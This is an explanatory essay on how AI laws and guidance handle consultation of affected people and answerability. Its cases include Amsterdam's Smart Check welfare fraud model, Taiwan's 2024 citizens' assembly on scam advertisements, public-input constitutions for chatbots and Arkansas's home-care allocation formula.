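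*The AI Omnibus* (2026) is a joint paper by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International. They welcome the survival of the rights assessment, which some in industry had wanted to remove. Their main worry about Article 27 is that a deployer will declare that the data protection assessment covers everything and do nothing more. Data protection assessments tend to concentrate on data security, but harm can come from automation itself or from data that is not personal. For example, the city could keep its files secure and still wrongly stop people's payments.

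ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) acknowledges that one of the signatories had recommended cross-references. The disagreement is therefore more about how deployers will use them than about the technique, and much depends on the AI Office's template. A form on which deployers had to record whom they spoke to and what those people objected to would lead to more consultation than Article 27 does on its own.

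Both papers oppose the delay, partly because it gives developers a reason to rush systems onto the market before December 2027. They also object to how the Commission prepared the omnibus. ECNL reports that the Commission mainly invited companies to its "reality check" meetings and did not consult the Advisory Forum, a body the Act creates to bring in outside views. In May 2026 the forum still did not exist. The Commission did hold an open call for evidence, but it lasted only four weeks and respondents had no impact assessment to comment on. Niestadt records that several business representatives wanted new dates, campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for them, and small firms asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

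### Two voluntary methods

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. States that join must ensure that whoever manages an AI system's risks considers, again "where appropriate", the views of people whose rights the system may affect. In November 2024 the organisation's committee on AI adopted a method for doing this, called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment).

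A HUDERIA assessment has four parts. The team first studies the system's purpose and setting to decide whether it needs a full assessment. It then works out who may be affected and how to involve them. Next, it rates each possible harm by its scale, the number of people exposed, its reversibility and its likelihood. Finally, it plans how to prevent or repair the harms. The team repeats the exercise as the system changes. Because it talks to people before it finishes the ratings, it may change a harm from "reversible" to "irreversible" after a claimant explains that a late payment can lead to the loss of a tenancy. But HUDERIA is only guidance, so even states that join the treaty may use another method, and a deployer that skips consultation faces no penalty under it.

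The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations involve potentially affected communities when they map a system's risks, and give them a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Kaminski and Malgieri found that NIST had weakened the text between drafts. An earlier version called for feedback from external stakeholders, while the final one called for feedback from people "external to the team" that built or deployed the system, which might include another department of the same company.

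Guidance like this can acquire legal force if a law refers to it. Under Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, a company that followed the NIST framework would have a defence against the state's attorney general. Kaminski and Malgieri describe how a company could consult a community, go ahead with a system despite the community's objection, and still count as compliant, because the framework obliges it neither to consult nor to listen. The attorney general and the legislators who might have changed the law in response may never learn of the objection.

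### Rules for governments' own systems

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments when they use software to make or support decisions about the public. Before a system goes live, the department answers a long questionnaire and publishes the results. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, such as more human involvement.

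The questionnaire asks whether the department has consulted people inside and outside government, and answering yes earns mitigation points. If a department collects at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15 per cent. A raw score of 55 per cent would put a system on the third level, which starts just above 50, but the reduction would bring it down to the second. This gives the department a reason to consult, but it earns the same points whether people welcomed the system or hated it. Consulting them may also reduce the safeguards it owes them. The directive's main outside check is peer review by experts. If a department ignores the directive, the consequences are administrative and stay within government.

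The strongest of these duties, which did not last, was in the United States. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on how federal agencies could use AI. For systems that affect people's rights, agencies had to consult the affected communities, including underserved ones, and use what they heard in their decisions about the system. If the feedback led an agency to conclude that a use would do more harm than good, the agency was supposed to drop it. The memorandum also addressed the city's excuse about fraudsters by allowing an agency that could not sensibly consult the people under investigation to consult a representative group instead. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that fell short unless they had an extension or a waiver.

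An agency still judged its own compliance, and a community it had ignored could not use the memorandum to force a stop. But by default, an agency that had not consulted could not use the system. That default lasted four months, until the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum kept the impact assessments and the general rule that agencies must stop using systems that fail the minimum requirements, and it gave agencies a year to comply. Consultation is now with "end users and the public". The end user of a benefit-screening model is the official who reads its flags, while the claimant is one member of the public. An agency could arguably meet the new wording by testing the software on its own staff and opening a web page for comments.

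### Six choices in writing a duty

Kaminski and Malgieri compare privacy and AI laws on both sides of the Atlantic and sort the differences into six choices that lawmakers face.

Most laws define stakeholders vaguely, as affected groups or external parties. Colorado's law on government use of facial recognition is a rare exception, because it borrows a definition of "disproportionately impacted community" from environmental law. An area qualifies if, for example, more than 40 per cent of its households have low incomes, belong to minorities or spend over 30 per cent of their income on housing. Officials can apply this test without asking a developer who counts as a stakeholder. But the test only identifies neighbourhoods, so it would miss kidney patients scattered across a country, as well as people whom only the model groups together.

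Lawmakers must also decide who may represent a group. Colorado reserved one seat on its facial recognition task force for someone to represent all such communities. Almost no law explains what representing a community means. Several documents suggest that developers hire diverse staff, which would require an employee to speak for a whole community to their own employer.

Consultation methods can range from surveys to the focus groups and round tables mentioned in the EU's law on online platforms. Capacity building means giving people the money, information and expert help to take part, and Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that explicitly funds it for affected people. Recording covers what the organisation must write down and who sees it. The final choice is the level of consultation, since a law can involve people in decisions about one system or in setting the rules for all systems. If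 people are consulted only about single systems, they have to repeat the same objection each time someone buys one.

The table applies the six choices to the instruments described above.

| Instrument | Who is heard | Who may represent them | Method | Help to take part | Record | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | People whose data is used | Their representatives | Open; a survey may do | None | Reasons for not consulting, under guidelines | One system |
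| EU AI Act, Article 27 and recital 96 | Affected groups, experts, civil society (optional) | Groups' representatives | Open | General aim of AI literacy | Results go to the authority; consultation need not be recorded | One system; Advisory Forum for policy |
| Council of Europe treaty and HUDERIA | People whose rights may be affected | Left to the assessor | Chosen to suit the purpose | General aim of digital skills | Risks and impacts | Both |
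| NIST framework | Users, affected communities, others | Undefined; diverse teams encouraged | Feedback and appeal channels | None | Internal | One system |
| Canada's directive | People inside and outside government | Undefined | Open | None | Published answers | One system |
| M-24-10 (replaced) | Affected and underserved communities, the public | A representative group in some cases | Hearings, user tests, comments | None | Annual inventory of AI uses | One system |
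| M-25-21 | End users and the public | Undefined | Similar to M-24-10 | None | Annual inventory of AI uses | One system |

The most damaging gap is probably the empty column on help. A company can send a lawyer to every assessment, while affected people might want to be heard in several places under the AI Act alone, including the Advisory Forum, the committees that write technical standards and the national regulators. The forum may be hard to join because its members must have recognised expertise in AI. Someone who has been through a wrongful benefit review knows a lot about AI systems, but may struggle to persuade the Commission that this knowledge counts as expertise.

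### Why most duties are soft

Kaminski and Malgieri's main finding is that most of these duties are soft. The typical wording is "may involve", "to the extent possible" or "where appropriate". They know of no law that requires a company or agency to follow stakeholders' recommendations.

Kaminski and Malgieri trace this to an alliance between two movements. Racial justice campaigners and advocates of participatory design wanted communities to have power over technology. Regulators often had no firm standards to impose and wanted companies to find and manage risks themselves. Both could support "stakeholder participation", and it entered the law as a tool of risk management. A company that manages its own risks also chooses its own tools, so it can decide that a particular system does not need consultation. Such participation may help improve a system, but it gives communities no way to refuse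 it. Kaminski and Malgieri add that legislators worry about the cost to companies, especially small ones.

This account fits the drafting history of some of the rules. In December 2023 California's privacy agency discussed requiring businesses that had not consulted anyone outside to explain why. In its formal proposal of November 2024, the agency said only that a risk assessment "may involve external parties". The account fits less well with some laws on public surveillance. In Washington State and Colorado, a state agency that wants to use facial recognition must hold at least three community consultation meetings and consider what people say. Weak consultation rules are therefore a choice, and legislators seem more willing to bind a government agency than a company. Kaminski and Malgieri expect this, because rules for agencies do not raise the same fears about costs to business.

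Under their mildest proposals, regulators could make companies explain why they consulted nobody, or report each time they overrode an objection. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress, would have made companies document which recommendations they had rejected and why, but it did not pass. A certain number of objections could trigger closer inspection. The state could fund participation through general taxation, fines or a levy on technology companies, so that community groups would not depend on the company they are supposed to criticise. The strongest proposal would give affected people a veto.

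Kaminski and Malgieri also admit that binding duties may overwhelm small companies and strain community groups. The best-funded groups might capture the process and crowd out more vulnerable ones, which seems likely whenever a law requires consultation without paying anyone to take part.

### From stakeholders to rights-holders

Kaminski and Malgieri propose treating affected people as rights-holders rather than stakeholders. A company can weigh a stakeholder's objection against other interests, such as its investors' wish to move quickly. Rights to privacy and equal treatment are supposed to take priority over such interests, and they bring in courts and human rights bodies that have no role in a company's risk management. Kaminski and Malgieri cite Indigenous peoples' collective control over their data as a strong version of the idea.

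The change of name would also leave fewer people with a claim to be heard. A landlord who receives rent late has an interest at stake but hardly a fundamental right, and neither does the next town's council. There is good reason to hear people with rights at stake first, but little reason to exclude everyone else.

The practical part of Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal is a group right to contest an AI system. Many laws already let individuals challenge an automated decision about themselves. Under the proposal, if enough people contested a system's decisions, its operator would have to notify the regulator, reassess the risks and perhaps redesign the system. If challenges reached a very high level, the regulator could order the operator to withdraw the system. Alternatively, one representative challenge could reopen the decisions about everyone in a group if the group showed that the system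 discriminates against its neighbourhood or community, or otherwise harms it.

Counting challenges can miss errors that affect people who are less likely to complain. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a study by the French data protection authority, which found that the people who complained to such authorities were mostly well-educated men with good incomes. Suppose the city reviews 4,000 claims a year and must reassess its model if 5 per cent of those claimants contest the review. The model wrongly flags 300 people who move often and pay their rent in cash. If all 300 contest, they make up 7.5 per cent of claimants and the city must reassess the model. If only 100 do, they make up 2.5 per cent and the city can keep using the model without reassessing it, although it has made the same mistakes. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that a lack of challenges should not count as evidence that a system is fine,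 and a low threshold would help.

A charity could avoid the counting by bringing a representative challenge, but it would need the city's or the developer's error rates for the group. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest that regulators share the results of risk assessments with affected groups, without disclosing genuine trade secrets. Without a rule like this, the right would mostly help groups whose mistreatment is already well documented.

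Somebody also has to bring the challenge. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or go to court on their behalf, and EU countries may allow such bodies to act without being asked. People who do not know that they belong to a group need the second route, but it could reopen decisions that some members were happy with. If the city had to redo every review of people who pay in cash, some people it had wrongly cleared might lose money. The simplest protection is to let the new decision replace the old one only if the claimant would be better off.

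## Does consultation change what is built or used?

Most of these laws let an organisation ask people for their views and then do as it likes. That would matter less if organisations usually acted on what they heard, but it is hard to find out whether they do. The organiser often writes the only account of a consultation, and a system that changes afterwards may have changed for some other reason. Amsterdam is an unusually well-documented case, because the city gave journalists its test results and several versions of its model.

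### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications in the caseworker's place. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

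National authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's team therefore chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The finished version scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of known addresses. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

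In autumn 2021 the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and people who spoke for them. Two more meetings followed. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Openresearch Amsterdam, a website hosted by the city, lists the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud. It thought that searching everyone's data for a few irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

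The team removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and carried on. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion in that group". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted Smart Check from the start. Both may be right, but the objection about proportionality could still be valid, and removing variables does not address it.

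### What the tests found

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published figures showing that the first model wrongly flagged 17.68 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70 per cent of Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to face a pointless investigation. But the model also flagged far more non-Dutch applicants in total, 53 per cent against 35. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch, so by that measure it was unfair to Dutch applicants.

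The city preferred the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That seems sensible, and benefit recipients would probably have had useful views on it, but the Participation Council had stopped taking part before the first results arrived in May 2022.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to applications with errors from people with a non-Western nationality, and more weight to their applications without errors. It did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities, but it widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked.

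In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction.

| Who screened the applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (14 per cent more likely), people without Dutch nationality (30 per cent) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
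| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men; the gap between nationalities had almost gone |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (22 per cent more likely), Dutch nationals and parents |

Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Openresearch Amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, which a direct comparison would require. The Lighthouse Reports account is better documented, but it relies on totals that the city calculated for the journalists, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Both accounts agree that the city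 could not rule out that the model discriminated.

### What ended Smart Check?

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. He afterwards told the city council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing after a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The elected council, which had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, endorsed his decision in April 2024.

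The immediate reason the city stopped was that the pilot showed bias. The Participation Council had asked it to stop twenty months earlier, but the city went on to train the model, correct it and use it on real people. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have kept going, even though the objection about proportionality would have been just as strong.

The objectors may still have affected how the city reacted to the result. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model, and a city under less scrutiny might have given it to them. Groot Wassink instead treated doubt about discrimination as a reason to stop. The childcare scandal, de Zwart's advice and the Participation Council's letter all gave him reasons to do so, though nobody can say how much each contributed. Openresearch Amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" in the development phase,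 which is fair as far as the model's variables are concerned. It also notes that the politicians' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, but their agreement isn't evidence that one group persuaded the other.

If the city had followed the advice in March 2022, it would have saved part of the project's roughly €535,000 cost and avoided the wrongful investigations in the pilot. But it might then never have measured the bias of its own caseworkers, and it has now gone back to relying on them. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the caseworkers' results either, since the council had always said that the existing system discriminated. Its members had wanted the city to work on the cost of living and the constant demands for paperwork, which no version of Smart Check would have changed.

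The Participation Council no longer exists. On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the pilot ended, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the by-law it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing alone is not evidence that the two events were connected.

### Taiwan's assembly and the scam advertisements

Taiwan's 2024 citizens' assembly looks like a much clearer success. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has described it in speeches. Advertisers were using AI-generated faces and voices of trusted public figures to sell fake investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random people, and 447 of those who answered met online in groups of about ten. They agreed on a package of recommendations. 85 per cent endorsed its core, and the rest could live with it. Within a year, scam advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94 per cent, in Tang's words "because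 we gave people a voice". Tang says in another speech that the package "became law".

The ministry reported that impersonation in scam advertisements had fallen by 94 per cent and investment scams by 96 per cent, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). These are the government's own figures, but there is no particular reason to doubt that a large fall took place. It is much less clear that the assembly caused it.

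The assembly covered more than scams. The detailed results in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, concern how large platforms should deal with false and AI-generated content. They list support for each proposal separately, and include no vote on a package and no proposal about verifying advertisers. Several of the figures are close to 85 per cent. After the discussion, 85.3 per cent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the integrity of information, 86.2 per cent agreed that the government should, and 85.5 per cent supported large fines for platforms that misuse AI. Many participants must have given primary responsibility to both platforms and the government. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) describes the 85 per cent as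 support for stronger self-regulation by platforms, which does not amount to a demand for a new law.

Most participants already supported regulation before the discussion. About 90 per cent wanted large fines, and the discussion reduced this by 4.4 points. The biggest change on any proposal was in support for making platforms disclose their algorithms, which fell from 83 to 56 per cent. These changes suggest that participants had thought about the question, but they mostly became more cautious.

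The anti-fraud programme was also older than the assembly. The government issued its first guidelines in July 2022 and strengthened them in May 2023, according to the Executive Yuan's *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024), and a 2023 law already required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. The assembly met on 23 March 2024. The cabinet approved a wider anti-fraud bill 47 days later, and the law took effect on 31 July. The assembly may have sped up the bill or made it stricter, but showing this would require comparing the bill with a draft from before 23 March. In its own report, the ministry says only that the event "will also correspond to" the bill.

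A more direct result was a meeting on 17 April, where Tang presented the assembly's conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records three requests: labels and sources for AI-generated answers, suspension of accounts that keep posting deceptive content, and marks showing which images and videos are AI-generated. Meta and Google mainly replied by describing labelling work already under way. Google, for example, had announced its new labels for YouTube the previous December. The assembly strengthened the minister's position in the meeting, but it is hard to find anything the companies did only because of it.

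The threat of fines probably had more influence on Meta. Regulators told the company that it would have to verify all its advertisers and pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. In Meta's own tests, verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it. The 29 and 94 per cent figures cover different ranges of advertisements, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that other measures caused much of the reduction.

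One of these measures was a filter, the kind of tool that Tang's speech plays down. At a press conference in June 2025, the ministry said that AI scanning had reduced fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. The ministry also ran an app for reporting scams. More than 500 people whom scammers had impersonated used it, and most of the tips came from 28 people, who each reported over 1,000 scams. The people who sent tips were far from a representative sample of the public, but their reports led fairly directly to the removal of advertisements.

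Some of the harm also moved abroad. When Meta's system blocked advertisements in Taiwan, it showed them more often to users in other countries, according to Meta's internal documents. Those users had no seat in the assembly, and the rules presumably left some of them worse off.

### Companies that ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to evaluate and revise its own answers. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution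 Anthropic had written itself, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution, so this case is the closest of these to a controlled experiment. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other refused to answer. Public input can therefore change how a model behaves, but it had much less effect on the models Anthropic sold. The public model remained a research project, though Anthropic later said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

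In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger comparison of public views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked different answers to the same prompts and explained their choices. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the existing document and that OpenAI changed it in response to some specific disagreements, so the consultation had a traceable effect. But OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements to act on, and it deferred or rejected some proposals. Participants also could not use the rankings to express the view that a chatbot should not answer such questions at all.

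Meta's forums on chatbots have a similar limit. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* emphasises, among other results, that participants viewed AI more favourably afterwards. A company could welcome this change in participants' views without altering its chatbot.

All these exercises consulted a general public. This makes sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and general publics sometimes protect minorities, as the disability principle shows. But a general sample includes few of the people most affected, and a method that favours wide agreement may well exclude their views. None of the exercises sought out people whom a chatbot had harmed, for example through bad medical advice. Taiwan's assembly also reserved no places for victims of fraud. Tang says that victims took part, but the organisers selected participants by age, sex, region and whether they used computers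 at work, and 88 per cent had at least a college degree.

### The wider record

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, gives a better idea of what is normal than individual cases, which attract attention because something notable happened in them. It draws on some 80 published papers on participatory AI projects and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Most of the projects consulted people about a limited part of a system, such as its interface or the preferences it should follow, after somebody else had decided its purpose. Very few let participants decide what to build or whether to build it. Organisers often relied on stand-ins for affected people, including designers who were supposed to represent users.

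This record may still be too favourable. Researchers who write a paper about participation have usually tried harder than a company that runs one focus group, and they are less likely to write up a project whose participants stopped responding. The commercial laboratories in *Going public* described participation as expensive, scattered between teams and rarely worth publicising. Even when input changes a system, it often comes from users or data workers, the groups that most projects in Kim and colleagues' more recent review recruited.

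### Participation-washing

Mona Sloane and colleagues made the best-known criticism of participation in AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first presented in 2020. They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to look fair while keeping every important decision. They distinguish three things called participation: work, such as labelling images, which people often do without pay or without knowing it; consultation on a single project; and a lasting relationship in which communities gain power. A company can offer either of the first two and take credit for the third. Sloane and colleagues propose paying people for the work and keeping a public database of failed participation for others to learn from.

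*Power to the People?*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, adds that participation can extract knowledge from a community for someone else's profit, and that it is no substitute for democratic government. The paper also gives favourable examples of participation, including Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build translation systems for their own languages and who chose the goal as well as the method.

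Defenders of consultation can reply that advice can be useful without being binding, as it is when it comes from doctors, auditors or scientific committees. Amsterdam's team learned from the Participation Council that benefit recipients saw the use of age as discrimination, and removed age from the model. Requiring the team to follow the council's advice would not have made that information any better. A binding vote might also have made the city less willing to show the council an unfinished model.

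This defence of consultation holds when the two sides want the same thing and one of them lacks information. The city didn't want to discriminate, so it listened to advice about discrimination. But it did want a fraud model, and advice against having one had no effect until the model failed by the city's own standard. Auditors also have power that benefit recipients lack. If a company ignores its auditor, the auditor can publish a critical opinion, and investors may sell their shares. The Participation Council could only withdraw, which at least prevented the city from claiming the council's approval.

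Consultation can even make refusal less likely. A team that has removed the worst variables has a better system and a record of listening, and both help it argue for going ahead. The improvements may be real, and some people who objected to the first version may be content with the second, so this isn't necessarily dishonest. But it is dishonest to invite people to discuss whether to use a system after the organisation has decided to use it.

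Organisers can avoid this with little effort. Before a consultation, they can publish which decisions are still open, including whether the project could be stopped. Afterwards, they can list each objection and what they did about it. Amsterdam's list would have shown that the city removed age from the model but refused to stop the project. Readers could then have asked why a fraud rate of 3 per cent justified scoring everyone who applied.

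## What answer are affected people owed when an AI system harms them?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to the city's fraud model before anyone used it. But once a system has stopped someone's benefit, that person needs an explanation, a way to dispute the decision, and the money back if the system was wrong. Answerability is the duty to give such people reasons, with some consequence if those reasons are inadequate.

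### An actor, a forum and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the invented city stops someone's housing benefit and that person appeals, the housing department is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The department's account is its letter and the case file. The tribunal decides whether this account is adequate, and can order the city to pay.

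Bovens argues that an actor that faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. The consequences can be fines, bad publicity or a minister's resignation, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, often cannot order anything but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister.

Organisations often offer published code or consultation instead of accountability, but neither meets this definition. Publishing a model's code helps a forum but does not create one. Consultation comes before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what somebody has already done. A city could publish its model, consult claimants and still answer to nobody for the payments it wrongly stops.

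The forum that holds a department to account doesn't have to include anyone affected. A department may answer to auditors every year for its error rate while no claimant learns why a payment stopped. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" to mean only giving reasons and treats consequences as a later step. Claimants need both reasons and consequences, and they need the reasons in a letter addressed to them.

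### Six parts of an answer

An adequate answer tells people that an AI system acted and gives reasons specific enough to dispute. It comes by a known date and puts them in touch with someone who can change the result. If the result was wrong, they also need a remedy, and the organisation has to fix the cause of the error so that it does not harm others.

American courts have considered several parts of this answer in cases about disabled people's care. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients reasons and a hearing before it stops their benefits. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reviews how judges have applied this ruling to software and finds that courts disagree about whether a notice must mention the software. Courts in Idaho and West Virginia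 did not require it, but one in Arkansas did. The Arkansas rule is better because someone who thinks a nurse set their hours of care will waste the appeal disputing the nurse's judgment.

The reasons have to include facts that a person can check. The Idaho judge told the state to disclose the scores an evaluator had given for each of a person's needs, and what the evaluator had observed. A claimant can then reply, for example, that the evaluator saw them lift a spoon on a good day. Judge Smith (2022), in *Elder v. Gillespie*, quotes a much worse notice from Illinois, which gave the recipient nothing to dispute because it explained a cut in home nursing as "based on the individual assessment and the medical documents provided".

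Most claimants don't need to see the formula, but somebody acting for them does, because the error may be in the formula itself. Idaho built its budget tool from only 733 of the 3,512 records it had, the ones it considered complete and reliable. It also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. A letter about one person's scores would not have revealed either problem, and both were discovered because more than 4,000 people sued together.

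A reviewer who can only confirm that the software ran correctly cannot help someone whose complaint is about the software itself. Some people also need help to appeal. The Idaho judge found that people with developmental disabilities could not appeal effectively alone, and ordered the state to make sure each had a suitable representative.

A deadline for a decision protects claimants only if they can manage until then. Someone who needs help eating can't wait six weeks. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, therefore requires at least ten days' notice of a cut. If the person appeals in time, the state must keep paying until after the hearing.

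Organisations are probably most likely to neglect the last part. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that even when people win their appeals, the algorithm does not change, so others have to appeal against the same error.

### Arkansas cuts home care

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and moving. His parents look after him at home in rural Arkansas, and Medicaid used to pay for 56 hours of their care a week. Under a new system, the state cut this to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed. The family began to consider a nursing home, which Ledgerwood said "would destroy my life".

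Before 2016 a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services assessed each person and set their hours. Under the new system the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could not change the result. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented the claimants, reports that a department review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of the people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The claimants said they had lost 43 per cent of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The department released no data on the size of the cuts, so there is no comparable figure for everyone else.

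The department had reason to want a formula, since two nurses may judge the same person differently. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* adds that the federal Medicaid agency approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

The department told claimants very little about the change. In December 2015 it wrote to them that "your services and provider will remain the same way". According to Midpage's (2017) summary of the claimants' case, the public notice of the new rule did not mention the new method. People who later received fewer hours wanted to know which of their answers had put them in their group, and why that group got 32 hours and not 40. A good letter could have answered the first question, but apparently nobody could answer the second. The department had set the hours for each group itself, and Legal Aid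 of Arkansas says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. The official in charge of the programme testified that they did not understand the 16-page formula and did not know of anyone in the department who could explain it.

The system also made mistakes by its own standard. Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube when the state cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. The mistake in her case was discovered only through a lawsuit. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that Brant Fries, who invented the formula, found during her trial that the department's software had put her in a group for people with milder needs than hers.

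The federal judge in Jacobs's case ordered the department to restore her hours until it explained the cut in writing. The explanation had to be "in plain and clear terms", refer to her assessment, group and the formula where they applied, and be as specific about her health as reasonably practicable. The judge did not require a general guide to how the formula worked. The department promised to fix its notices for everyone.

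Ledgerwood and six others sued in a state court in January 2017 on a different ground. They argued that the department had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. In February Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven or using the formula to cut their hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld this order in November. It accepted that the cuts caused harm that money could not repair, since claimants described going without food and staying in soiled clothes. On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the formula to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule.

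Four days later the department issued an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. Griffen blocked that too and held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because it considered the emergency rule properly adopted, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then the department had held five public hearings and issued a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted the ban in October 2018. Because the claimants had won on procedural grounds, the state could bring the formula back by following the required steps.

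The procedure still had some value because it gave disabled people a hearing before legislators. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that a committee chairman, Kim Hammer, approved the rule but told them that the formula "is not the system we want". The state replaced the formula in January 2019.

The replacement also runs a nurse's questions through an algorithm, and it led to new lawsuits. Ginger Elder and two other people appealed against its results and asked to keep their care in the meantime. The department cut or ended it anyway, leaving them without services for two to three months. Smith records that the department admitted this and called it a mistake. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that each of the three received $120,000. The department also agreed to continue benefits automatically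 for anyone who appeals in time, to meet Legal Aid at least quarterly, and to report the number of appeals. The settlement came more than seven years after the first cuts.

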